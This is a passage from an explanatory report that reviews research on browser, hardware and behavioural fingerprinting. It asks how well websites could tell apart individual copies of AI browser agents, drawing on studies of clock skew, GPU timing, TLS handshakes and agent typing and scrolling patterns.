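4. For every pair, they counted how many of the 262 attributes were identical.
5. They accepted a pair as the same browser if the count reached a threshold, and calculated both error rates at each possible threshold, averaged over the six months.

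Genuine pairs agreed on 248.64 attributes on average, and impostor pairs on 127.41. At a threshold of 234, the system would reject 0.95% of genuine pairs and accept 0.32% of impostor pairs. At 232, the two error rates were equal, at 0.61%. (The researchers swap the names of the two kinds of error in their text, which makes no difference at the point where they are equal.)

A threshold of 232 lets a browser change up to 30 attributes and still pass. Suppose an update changes 12 attributes on someone's laptop. The new fingerprint matches the stored one on 250 attributes, so the site accepts it. A stranger's computer matches on perhaps 130 and fails. But if two computers in a university library have the same software and differ in only seven attributes, they match on 255, and the site would accept either one in place of the other.

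The test contained no pair as similar as those library computers. The closest impostor pair agreed on 253 attributes, so no random pair had identical fingerprints, even though nearly a fifth of the fingerprints in the data belonged to more than one browser. Two browsers picked at random from nearly two million almost never come from the same small group of lookalikes. The 0.61% therefore describes how often a random stranger's browser would pass.

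Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, criticise the use of equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. This ratio doesn't bias the error rates, but it hides how false matches accumulate in a search. They calculate that with 25,000 users the method would produce 78 false matches for each true one, with a recall of 99.4%, a precision of 1.3% and an F1 score of 0.025. They appear to count each pair of users once; searching the whole list for every visitor would give about twice as many false matches.

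The criticism applies to identification, but Andriamilanto and colleagues proposed the method for verification. A visitor names an account and gives its password, and the site checks the fingerprint only against that account's browsers. 0.61% is a good result for this purpose, but it is little help to the staff in the cancelled-ticket case, who have no named account to check against.

### Why 17 attributes gave a much lower figure

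Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, analysed data from the same experiment, covering the same visitors and six months, and found a unicity rate of only 33.6%. They used 17 attributes instead of 216 so that they could compare their results with AmIUnique, an earlier study that had used those 17.

Removing attributes merges fingerprints that differ only in those attributes. Suppose two laptops have the same browser version, fonts, plugins and graphics, but one has a taller window. Both may be unique if the fingerprint includes window height, but without it they fall into the same anonymity set and neither is unique. Window height was not among the 17, and it is hard to infer from anything else. Knowing the single attribute that best predicts it still leaves about 4 bits of uncertainty.

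Earlier studies had reported much higher rates of unique fingerprints with a similarly small number of attributes. Panopticlick, the first large study, found 83.6% in 2010, and AmIUnique found 89.4% a few years later. Gómez-Boix and colleagues explain the difference mainly by who took part. Both earlier studies collected fingerprints through websites that attracted people interested in online tracking, who are more likely to run Linux or change their settings. The disappearance of plugins also made ordinary browsers more alike.

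Kamath and Lassonde (2025) published fingerprints from 8,400 people in the US, together with their demographics, in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* According to a summary by Lantern (2025), about 60% of them had a unique fingerprint on 13 attributes. This share is between those found in the earlier studies. It rose with age and fell with income.

| Study | People fingerprinted | Attributes | Unicity, all devices | Unicity, mobile |
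|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick, 2010 | Visitors to a site about tracking | 8 to 10 | 83.6% | – |
| AmIUnique, 2014–15 | Visitors to a site about tracking | 17 | 89.4% | 81.0% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues, data from 2016–17 | Readers of French news and weather | 17 | 33.6% | 18.5% |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues, data from 2016–17 | Readers of French news and weather | 216 | 81.8% | 39.9% |
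| Kamath and Lassonde, published in 2025 | 8,400 people in the US | 13 | About 60% | – |

A sample of 8,400 contains far fewer potential lookalikes than a sample of two million, so the 2025 figure isn't evidence that browsers have become more distinctive since 2017. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that it is still unclear whether findings about uniqueness generalise across devices, populations and real browsing conditions. A unicity rate measured on people's browsers is therefore a poor guide to agents, which differ from those populations far more than the populations differ from one another.

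Gómez-Boix and colleagues also found that changing some feature of a shared fingerprint would very probably make it unique. Adding one unusual font to one copy of an agent might likewise make that copy identifiable, but only until the operator removed the font or installed it on the other copies.

### Standardised browsers

Andriamilanto and colleagues advise sites to test fingerprints on a population similar to their own visitors, because of cases like the standardised university browsers. They give no figure for the university but cite Andriamilanto (2020), *Leveraging browser fingerprinting for web authentication*, a doctoral thesis that assessed fingerprints on four real datasets, one covering nearly two million browsers.

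Among browsers used by people, those on university computers are the most like the browsers of cloned agents. University technicians typically buy many computers of one model, install the same software on all of them and send out updates centrally. A company that runs an agent on rented servers standardizes its machines in much the same way, probably more thoroughly, because it can start every server from a copy of one disk.

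Phones are more likely than personal computers to share a fingerprint with many other devices. Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that about 59% of mobile fingerprints belonged to groups of more than 50 identical ones, compared with only 8% of those from personal computers. The largest mobile group had 13,241 members, and the largest among personal computers had 1,394. To single out one phone in the largest group, a site would need another 13.7 bits of information beyond the fingerprint. Collecting 216 attributes would make these groups smaller, but more attributes help only if the devices differ in them.

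Less distinctive fingerprints can be more permanent. Andriamilanto and colleagues found that phones' fingerprints were generally more stable than those of desktop computers, even though far fewer were unique. Copies of an agent on a vendor's servers might have fingerprints that are even more stable and even less likely to be unique.

### Following a browser as its fingerprint changes

A site that looks for an exact match soon loses track of most browsers. *SoK* reports that 80% of fingerprints change within 10 days. This can happen even when 91% of attributes stay the same, because a single changed attribute changes the whole fingerprint. To recognise a browser for longer, a site has to link its new fingerprint to the old one.

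FP-Stalker was an influential early attempt to link a browser's fingerprints as they change over time. Vastel (2019), who helped to develop it, collected 122,000 fingerprints from 2,346 browsers for a doctoral thesis. When a new fingerprint arrives, the program first uses rules to exclude earlier fingerprints that could not have come from the same browser. For example, a browser doesn't turn from Firefox into Chrome, and its version number should not go down. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that each remaining candidate came from the same browser as the new fingerprint. If one candidate scores high enough, and clearly higher than those from other browsers, the program links it to the new fingerprint. Otherwise it treats the visitor as new.

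According to *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the field, some browsers changed within a day while others went several weeks without changing. Given one fingerprint every three days, FP-Stalker tracked browsers for 51.8 days on average, and 26% of them for more than 100 days.

The result depends on the data, how often people visit, and the number of browsers. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) reports a median tracking time of 17.5 days when FP-Stalker was rerun on different data with one visit a week. Adding graphics processor timing raised the median to 28 days. Crichton and colleagues note that linking methods of this kind achieved their results on samples of 1,000 to 2,000 users and performed poorly on larger ones.

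This approach would fail for identical copies. If a new visit fits two of them equally well, the program cannot pick one and treats the visitor as new.

### Browsing habits over two years

People's habits last longer than their browsers' settings. Crichton and colleagues studied web addresses that a security toolbar for Internet Explorer recorded in Japan over 25 months, from January 2019 to February 2021. About 150,000 people used the toolbar on an average day.

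The researchers call the pattern of websites that a person visits a behavioural fingerprint. Unlike typing and scrolling, which a single site can observe, this pattern can be collected only by a party that sees visits across many sites, such as an advertising network or an internet provider. For each user on each day, the researchers counted visits to the 10,000 most popular websites and gave less weight to those that everybody visits. They trained a neural network on data from before a cutoff date, then tested whether it could identify the user from each later day's visits.

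With 150,000 users, the F1 score was about 0.4. Each class was one person, so this score measures how well individuals can be told apart, unlike an F1 score for agent products. Even when the network failed to name the right person, it usually narrowed the search a great deal. On average it could exclude 141,930 of the 150,000 users, and on more than half of the days it left fewer than ten candidates. Combining several days also helped, and the F1 score reached 0.821 with 25,000 users and 50 days of browsing from each after the cutoff.

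To measure permanence, the researchers took 25,000 regular users and widened the gap between the training days and the test days:

| Gap between training and test | F1 score | Average number of users left as candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 422 (1.7%) |
| 540 days | 0.339 | 1,784 (7.1%) |

Most of the information about who was browsing remained after a year and a half. This is much better evidence of long-term permanence than the French study provides, because the researchers directly compared the same people's old and new behaviour.

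This was a closed-set test, and the researchers expect that real newcomers would lower the network's accuracy. They also estimated that habits and browser fingerprints together could reach an F1 score of 0.869 among 100,000 users. They had no browser fingerprints for these people, so they combined their own results with the error rate from the French data and assumed that a person's habits and device are independent.

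The researchers found that people were easier to identify if they kept returning to niche websites. Someone who reads the same local newspaper and the same hobby forum every day leaves a recognisable pattern. An agent visits the sites its task requires, so if one person asks it to check those two sites every morning, it will reproduce part of that person's pattern, as would another agent working for the same person. The pattern identifies the user rather than the agent. That might be what the staff in the ticket case want most, but an airline can see only the visits to its own website.

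### What carries over to agents

The methods of these studies apply to agents better than their numerical results do. Researchers could count matching attributes and compare old visits with new ones for agents just as they do for browsers. But the browsers were distinctive because people had bought different devices, installed different software and arranged their screens differently. How much of that variety remains among agents depends on where they run.

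| Source of variety among people | Agent in the user's own browser | Agents on a vendor's identical servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and installed fonts | Still present, but they identify the user's machine | The same for every copy |
| Window size | Often the user's own | Probably one default |
| Timing of updates | Follows the user's browser | The vendor can update every copy at once |
| Favourite websites | Partly present, through the user's requests | Partly present, through each user's requests |

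An agent that works in its user's everyday browser may therefore be about as recognisable as that browser. A site would recognise the browser whether the agent or the user was in control.

Updates help to distinguish people's browsers. Andriamilanto and colleagues note that two browsers with the same fingerprint become distinguishable for a while if one updates first. Crichton and colleagues add that when many browsers update together, linking old fingerprints to new ones becomes harder, because every browser that has just changed is a possible match. A vendor that updates all its agents' servers overnight would remove the temporary differences and make every one of those agents a possible match.

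The French data also provide little information about automated visitors because the researchers tried to exclude them. They deleted 53,251 entries whose User-Agent header, which names the browser, contained keywords typical of robots. This removed only robots whose headers identified them. An agent using an ordinary copy of Chromium can send an ordinary header, so a similar study today would probably count many agents as people's browsers.

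Such a study would also mislabel agents. If a hundred customers' agents visited from one server address, each with the same fingerprint and a fresh cookie, each cookie identifier would appear only once. Without the alternation between identifiers that revealed identical browsers in the French data, the researchers' merging rule would count all hundred agents as one browser with a very stable fingerprint.

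## Experiments on machines with identical specifications

Ordinary fingerprinting tools almost completely fail to distinguish machines with the same hardware and software. *DRAWNAPART* tested two of these tools on four sets of identical office PCs. One gave every PC in a set the same computer fingerprint, and two sets with different hardware also shared a fingerprint. The other, a commercial service, gave a unique fingerprint to one of ten PCs in one set and one of 15 in another, while all the other PCs shared fingerprints.

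No two chips or quartz crystals are exactly alike, even when built to the same specification, and timing measurements can reveal the differences remotely. Researchers have tried this with clocks, processors and graphics chips, mostly on physical machines in labs and homes. But many agents run on rented servers, where several customers may share one machine.

### Clock skew

A computer keeps time with a quartz crystal that runs slightly fast or slow. A clock that gains 50 microseconds per second, or 50 parts per million (ppm), is 4.3 seconds fast after a day. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, showed how to measure this rate, the clock skew, from a computer's network traffic:

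1. Many computers put a timestamp from an internal clock in every packet they send over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic.
2. The receiving server notes when each packet arrives by its own clock.
3. For each packet, it takes the time that has passed on the sender's clock since the first packet and subtracts the time that has passed on its own.
4. It plots these differences and fits a line along their upper edge, because network delays can only make a timestamp look too old.
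5. The slope of the line is the skew.

"Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting" measured the clock skews of 69 apparently identical Windows PCs in a student lab over 38 days. The skews ranged from about −6 to 49 parts per million (ppm). Each PC's highest and lowest daily estimates differed by 0.71 ppm on average and 5.32 ppm at most. The researchers could easily distinguish some of the PCs but not others. The paper gives no accuracy figure, but the range contains only about 56 steps of 1 ppm, so at least a dozen of the PCs must have shared a step with another. In traffic from an internet backbone, the researchers estimated that clock skew provided about six bits of information, enough to divide machines into 64 equal groups.

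A single laptop's clock skew varied by less than 0.7 ppm between homes, campuses and a public library on both coasts of North America. Summer heat made little difference, although the researchers did not study temperature rigorously. Switching a Windows laptop to battery power changed its skew.

Clock skew is therefore fairly permanent but not very distinctive, and Kohno and colleagues expected it to be most useful for showing that a device was not involved in an incident. *Web Tracking* (2015), a survey, draws the same conclusion. If the visitor who cancelled the ticket had a skew of 40 ppm, that would help to clear a laptop with a skew of 5 ppm but would be weak evidence against any particular laptop with a skew of 40 ppm.

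Timestamps can also be hard to collect. Windows left them out by default, and *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* found that Windows 8.1 still did. Kohno and colleagues obtained them from older versions by having the server include a timestamp in its reply, against the rules of the protocol, after which the Windows machine sent them too. If an agent connects through a proxy that opens its own connection to the site, the site measures the proxy's clock.

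### Timing a computation

*Clock Around the Clock* (Sanchez-Rola, Santos and Balzarotti, 2018) compares two clocks inside the same computer, one that paces the processor and one that keeps the time. A program times how long the computer takes to generate random numbers. If the processor's clock is slightly fast relative to the other, the job finishes slightly sooner. The program repeats this 50 times for each of 1,000 job sizes and records the most common time for each size, which filters out the effect of most interruptions. Two fingerprints match if at least half of the most common times in one also occur in the other's measurements.

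When installed as an ordinary program, the fingerprinting method distinguished every PC in a group of 176 identical machines and in another group of 89. A random guess among 176 would be right 0.6% of the time. The method also recognised machines under full load, at twice the usual processor temperature, and two months later.

A website can't install a program on a visitor's computer, so it would have to use the browser version, which did much worse because browsers offer a coarser timer. About two thirds of the PCs each matched between a third and two thirds of the others in their group. The ranges Sanchez-Rola and colleagues report imply an average false match rate between 33% and 66%. The browser version still did better than canvas and WebGL image fingerprints, which were the same on every PC.

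This browser test later stopped working. When *DrawnApart* repeated it on identical PCs, every reading was either zero or five microseconds, and the results contained nothing useful. *DrawnApart* attributes this to changes in Chrome from July 2018, when Google made its timers less precise to block Spectre, a family of attacks that steal data by measuring tiny delays. *SoK* states that software updates cannot mitigate the manufacturing variations behind hardware fingerprints. Updates cannot change the crystal itself, but they can make the browser's timer less precise, and a website can measure the crystal only through that timer.

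Slower effects remain measurable. In *CPU-Auth*, Swift (2024) alternated heavy computation with pauses to keep the processor changing speed, and recorded how long a fixed task took. A neural network then predicted whether two recordings came from the same device with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched every pair from the same device, but also wrongly matched about one in ten pairs from different devices. However, Swift compared visitors' devices without restricting the pairs to identical models, and left that harder test to future work, along with the effects of time, temperature and background load.

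*Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly* (2025) timed compiled code in 158 browser instances, some of them in virtual machines. The timings varied with the operating system, browser and device configuration. Outside iOS, two of the tests distinguished Chrome and Edge from Firefox and Safari. This helps to recognise a browser but not to tell copies of an agent apart, since they normally all come with the same browser.

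### Timing a graphics processor

DrawnApart gives the best evidence that a web page can separate identical machines. A graphics processor (GPU) has many execution units that work in parallel, and some are slightly faster than others. A page can't time a single unit directly, so the script does it indirectly:

1. It asks the browser to draw several points at once through WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics. The graphics software tends to give the same points to the same units each time.
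2. For most points, it supplies a fixed position. For a few chosen points, it makes the GPU work out the position with a slow calculation.
3. The drawing is complete only when the slowest unit has finished, so the total time depends on the units that got the slow calculation.
4. It repeats this with different points and stores the list of times, called a trace.
5. A classifier trained on traces from known devices decides which of them produced a new trace.

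The team tested 88 devices in nine classes. The desktop computers in each class came from a single order and ran the same system image in the same temperature-controlled lab. The phone classes each contained more than one model, so the phones within a class were less alike than the desktops. The table shows the best result from up to three ways of measuring time.

| Devices | Number | Accuracy by chance | Best accuracy |
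|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, Intel i5-3470 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| PCs, Intel i5-4590 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| PCs, Intel i5-8500 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% |
| PCs, Nvidia GTX1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Apple Mac mini M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 series | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 series | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 series | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 series | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% |

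These are favourable conditions. The classifier needed about 500 traces per device to approach its peak accuracy, it had already been trained on every device it had to identify, and the team could tune the method to each class of device. With a different timing method, accuracy on the i5-3470 PCs fell from 93% to 36.3%.

The team also tested which component produced the signal. When they swapped the hard disks of two PCs, the classifier still identified each PC correctly. When they put the disks back and swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the classifier mistook each PC for the other. An agent stored on one of those disks, with all its memory and cookies, would have taken on the other PC's fingerprint.

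### How long the graphics signal lasts

For 24 days, the team repeatedly restarted the browsers on 21 identical PCs and collected new traces. Accuracy stayed above chance throughout, although it declined slightly in Chrome. Temperatures between 26.4 °C and 37 °C had no effect.

Rebooting the computers lowered accuracy much more, to 50.3% for a classifier trained on the i5-3470 PCs. Some PCs kept their fingerprints, while the fingerprints of others changed significantly with every restart. Updating Chrome from version 80 to 81 also lowered accuracy, from about 90% to about 60%. Training on traces from both versions brought it back to about 90%, but a site would have to collect those traces from each device first.

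The method was also much weaker outside the lab. In a test on traces collected from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months, the system used GPU timing alone and picked the right device 5.44% of the time when it had one earlier collection from each device, compared with 0.05% by chance. With ten earlier collections, it reached 9.22%. GPU timing can extend tracking when combined with other attributes, but it is too inaccurate to identify a device reliably on its own.

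Newer graphics interfaces may improve the signal. The team built a prototype in which the GPU's workers race for access to a shared resource and a script records the order in which they get it. The prototype identified the i5-3470 PCs with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds, down from about eight seconds. It used an experimental interface that Chrome has since dropped in favour of WebGPU, which lets web pages run general computations on the GPU.

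WebGPU is now available in the major browser families. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 1,095 WebGPU records from volunteers and found 1,095 distinct signatures, which added about 7.1 bits of identifying information to what the browser and operating system already revealed. But exact signatures were less stable across repeat visits. The result doesn't show that WebGPU can recognise one of a thousand identical servers, because the volunteers had different kinds of hardware and noise alone can make every record distinct.

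### Shared hosts and missing graphics processors

Cloud companies commonly divide a physical host into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, or into containers, which isolate programs under a shared operating system. Kohno and colleagues measured five virtual machines running on one PC under VMware. Their skews were above 400 ppm and kept changing. A site could therefore tell that the machines were virtual, but could hardly use the skew to recognise one later. In another test, a program imitated 200 computers on one machine. Their clocks ran almost in step, which revealed that they shared a host. Both tests date from 2004, and modern virtual machines may keep time differently.

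*Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes two ways to fingerprint physical hosts from inside Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' code in instances that it starts on demand. The researchers used the fingerprints to work out where Google placed instances, and then found a way to share a host with 61% to 100% of a victim's instances in three data centres. They ran their own code inside the cloud, whereas a website can only run scripts in the agent's browser. A website that treated a matching fingerprint as proof of a returning agent could also accuse the wrong customer, because different instances on the same host can produce the same match.

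Other customers' work could also disturb the timings. Santos-Grueiro found that a web page could use WebGPU to tell whether another program on the same computer was using the GPU, with a macro F1 of 0.946 on an Apple M1, so the other program can presumably also distort a GPU fingerprint. Swift's method seems vulnerable too, since heavy use by another customer can change the speed of a shared processor.

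Many servers have no GPU. Noever and McKee (2026) note in *Rendering on Real Silicon* that headless Chromium frequently falls back to drawing graphics in software on the main processor. DrawnApart then has no GPU execution units to compare. Differences between processors might still affect the drawing time, but none of these studies tested that on identical hosts.

Software rendering does reveal the kind of visitor. Noever and McKee measured an average of 26.3 milliseconds per frame in 273 software-rendered sessions and 5.1 milliseconds in 26 sessions that people ran on real GPUs. A site may not need to time frames, because the browser often reports the renderer's name. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) lists "SwiftShader", Google's software renderer, as a common sign of a virtual machine or headless browser. Every copy of an agent on servers using SwiftShader would report the same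 name.

Running headless seems to change frame timing even on a real GPU. On Intel graphics with the same browser engine, Noever and McKee found 2.6 times as much variation between successive frames in headless sessions as in sessions with a person at the screen. The headless sessions came from only two GPUs, so part of the difference may be due to those particular machines. If the effect is general, a site that enrolled an agent while its window was visible might fail to recognise it later in headless mode.

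### Identifying the host without identifying the instance

Even a perfect hardware fingerprint would identify only the machine, and the resulting errors depend on how the agent runs.

| How the agent runs | What a perfect host fingerprint would show | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Several instances share a host | The same fingerprint for all of them | False matches |
| The vendor destroys the container after each task | The next customer's instance on that host has the same fingerprint | False matches |
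| The instance moves to another host | A new fingerprint for the same instance | False non-matches |
| The agent runs on its user's laptop | The same fingerprint for the user and all agents on the laptop | False matches within one household |

Suppose a vendor runs 20 instances on each of 1,000 hosts, and a site can identify every host without error. The fingerprint then narrows 20,000 candidates to 20, which supplies about 10 of the 14.3 bits needed to identify one instance.

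The next day, the vendor assigns every session to a host at random. The agent that visited yesterday has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being assigned to the same host, and so does any other customer's agent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a match is no evidence that the agent has returned. Real placement is probably not quite random, and a customer who rents a dedicated server would be much easier to recognise. A site can't tell from the fingerprint alone which of these arrangements applies.

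The vendor's logs could supply the missing information, as they could for an IP address. But the logs would normally list hosts by name or address, so the vendor would first have to fingerprint its own machines.

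## Experiments that classify agent products

Even if a site can't recognise an agent's host, it can record what the agent does. In 2026, three research teams sent agents to websites they had built and trained classifiers to tell the visitors apart. The best classifiers made almost no mistakes. All three teams labelled visits by product, but some of their data also help indicate how well a site could distinguish two copies of the same product.

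### How the three teams set up their tests

Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each, dividing the runs among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarising a forum thread in a reply to it. Each run had its own copy of the site at an address containing ten random characters, so the researchers knew which agent had produced each record. Agents that run locally used a MacBook, a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop, or whichever of these they supported. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on their vendors' servers. The 56 human participants, all students, did each task three times on their own computers. The team derived 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones from each visit. They trained a classifier built from many small decision trees on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

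In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded network traffic as well as behaviour, using a system called MARK. They ran six agents 30 times each. Three were open-source harnesses (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) using the same OpenAI model, and the other three were the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT computer-use agents. Every agent got the same instructions to visit seven pages and do something natural on each. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and another delayed its confirmation message by up to three seconds. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on 29 runs of each agent and tested it on the remaining one.

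*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a site can learn from a single request, without watching any behaviour. Over four weeks, the researchers sent six agents, several older automation tools and their own everyday browsers to honeypot sites, which exist only to record visitors, and collected 1,383 usable visits. Some agents ran on the researchers' two Linux machines and others in the cloud.

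The table gives the F1 scores for each kind of fingerprint. Scores in different columns aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different sets of classes.

| Fingerprint | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network provider | – | – | 0.540 |
| TLS handshake | – | 0.744 | 0.415 |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.790 | Counted with the browser |
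| Timing of requests | – | 0.852 | – |
| Browser attributes | 0.822 | – | 0.931 |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 1.000 | – |
| Everything combined | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Behaviour gave the highest scores, mainly because developers have programmed their agents to enter text in different ways. These are the averages that Wang and colleagues measured, in milliseconds:

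| Visitor | How it enters text | Pause between keys | Time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Atlas | Triggers a paste event by program | – | – |
| Comet | Triggers a paste event, on Windows after pressing Ctrl+A | – | 3.0 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field by program, or types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10.2 |
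| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters, fills in the rest by program | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| People | Type | 120.4 | 97.5 |

People also often press the next key before releasing the last one. Smaller habits help separate the products. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, so on the flight form it produces about twice as many change events (the browser's signal that a field has a new value) as other agents. ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the paste shortcut is Cmd+V.

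Scrolling depends on how the harness shows pages to the model. Skyvern and Manus often jumped instantly to the element they needed, which is easy for software that reads the page's underlying structure. ChatGPT Agent, Claude and several others scrolled in separate bursts, as an agent would if it had to take a new screenshot to see what had appeared. All seven agents moved the pointer to its target in a single jump and clicked. A person's pointer leaves a curved trail, and the range of angles in that trail was the second most important feature.

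These traits seem to belong to the harness and its automation library. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, using 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The agent was detectable because Playwright does not produce the stream of pointer and wheel events that a physical mouse does, and not because of the rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting that the researchers had expected. Two features, such as the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks that follow a pointer jump, were enough to detect every agent session. The comparison with people was somewhat uneven, since the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and the agents were doing other things. But the missing events follow from how Playwright works, so every agent that uses it in the same way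 should lack them too.

An agent's behaviour also changes with its instructions. In the forum task, Wang and colleagues asked all the agents to type their replies rather than paste them. Only Claude switched from filling in text programmatically to pressing keys. Its typing on the forum would therefore have been quite different from what a site had enrolled during a flight booking.

The researchers then trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Using only behaviour, its F1 score fell to 0.80 when they held out the forum task, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser attributes raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the agents used the same computers and servers for all three tasks, so the browser attributes may have helped simply by identifying those machines.

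Classifiers seem to stay more accurate on new tasks when the categories are broader. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a shop by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Their classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they had not seen in training, but only had to distinguish people, bots and agents.

### Cipher order and the host's processor

Network fingerprints identified agents much less accurately than behaviour did. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemini's F1 score was 0 with both TLS features and HTTP headers, so neither method labelled a single Gemini run correctly. Claude and ChatGPT scored between 0.44 and 0.56. The three agents' connections were almost identical, so the classifier had to guess among them. Two copies of one product are unlikely to be easier to tell apart than these products from three different companies.

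One of the most useful TLS features was the order of ciphers, and it probably describes the host's processor:

1. The browser's cipher list is in order of preference, and two of the main options are AES and ChaCha20.
2. Many processors have special circuits that make AES fast. Without them, ChaCha20 is usually the faster choice.
3. Chromium checks whether AES acceleration is available and puts AES first if it is, or ChaCha20 first if it isn't.
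4. The site sees the order and can infer something about the machine.

Browser Use and Skyvern put AES first, while AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT put ChaCha20 first. The pattern held in at least 93% of each agent's connections. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the machines the agents ran on. If so, moving Browser Use to a host without AES acceleration would put it in the other group. The feature gives a site at most one bit of information, and a thousand copies of an agent on the same type of server would all have the same preference.

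Browser Use stood out in two other ways. It gave its third request on a connection a priority of 220, while the other agents used 256, perhaps because it used a slightly different build of Chrome. In 89% of its requests, it sent a combination of headers that a normal browser would not produce. Both traits help recognise the product, but a new release could remove either one.

The order of the headers varied widely. For Claude, the researchers recorded 207 different orders in 210 page requests. This is close to perfect unicity, but the order changed from page to page within a single run, so it cannot be used to recognize an agent. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents rearrange their headers to suit the task. A simpler explanation may be that their own logging software changed the order, since it is written in Go, whose standard web library does not preserve header order.

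All six agents behaved differently enough to be told apart. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT differed in how far they moved the pointer and how many keys they pressed. Only AutoGen and Browser Use found the button that appeared on hovering. The other four skipped the page with the delayed confirmation in all 30 runs, which the researchers attribute to these agents planning their whole route before starting. A habit that appears in every run is very useful for recognising a product, but it can't distinguish one run from another.

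### Cloud agents and local agents

Fayolle and colleagues summarised each TLS handshake with JA4, a standard code that reflects, among other things, how many ciphers and extensions the client offers. They found 21 different codes. All 65 visits by ChatGPT Agent had the same code, which no other tool in the study shared. A site could have used the code to identify the product from its first message, but not to tell the 65 sessions apart.

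Other cloud agents were nearly as uniform. Of 128 visits by Browser Use's ordinary cloud version, 126 had the same code. The other two had a different code only because the browser was resuming an earlier encrypted connection. Skyvern's 206 visits split almost evenly between two codes, which differ in the same way. This variation shows whether a browser has connected recently, so it doesn't identify any particular instance.

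Local agents were harder to tell apart by their connections. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and the local version of Browser Use all ran in the Chrome installed on the researchers' machines, and their most common codes also appeared when the researchers browsed by hand. Using both IP addresses and TLS, the classifier identified the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local ones.

Browser attributes separated most of the local agents, partly because each tool starts the browser with different permissions, such as those for the camera and notifications. Some of the separation between agents and people may be accidental. The most common screen size in the human visits was 2560 × 1440, while Claude, OpenClaw and local Browser Use most often reported 1920 × 1080. The researchers used the same two machines for all of these visits, so the difference may only reflect which monitor they had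 plugged in.

Fayolle and colleagues, working in France, found that ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues found the same two values in California, using different tasks and websites and presumably different accounts. The agreement is good evidence that these traits belong to OpenAI's product or its servers rather than to an instance or a user.

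Browser Use's cloud version varied much more. Its visits came through 35 networks, partly because the company routes traffic through home internet connections. The number of processor cores ranged from 2 to 64. A site could tell many of these sessions apart, but it could recognise a customer's agent later only if that agent received the same configuration again, which the experiment did not test. Browser Use starts each session with a fresh browser profile by default.

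Cookies were the most promising way to link sessions. ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw kept cookies between sessions, and Skyvern sometimes did. Claude for Chrome used the cookies already in its user's browser, so the agent and the user shared an identifier. A cookie like this could distinguish two customers of the same product, but several agents can share one browser profile and its cookies.

### How often two sessions of one product match

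The data that Wang and colleagues published on browser fingerprints allow a rough estimate of how well such fingerprints separate sessions of one product. If a share *qᵢ* of sessions shows fingerprint *i*, two sessions picked at random have the same fingerprint with probability

*P*(match) = Σ *qᵢ*²

Manus produced five fingerprints in 1,000 runs, and one of them covered 96.56%. That fingerprint contributes 0.9656², or 93.2 percentage points, to the probability of a match. The other four add at most about 0.1 percentage points. For some products, the published shares give only a minimum for this probability.

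| Visitor | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest | Chance that two random sessions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Manus | 5 | 96.56% | 93% |
| Comet | 2 | 51.17% | 50% |
| Skyvern | 2 | 51.31% | 50% |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | 50.00% | 50% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64.32% | At least 43% |
| Browser Use | 4 | 41.44% | At least 29% |
| People | 57 | 12.50% | At least 3% |

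If a site treated identical browser fingerprints as proof that the same Manus instance had returned, its false match rate would be about 93%. Manus fingerprints provided an average of about a quarter of a bit of information about the session, compared with about 5.5 bits for the students' browsers. Identifying one session among 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

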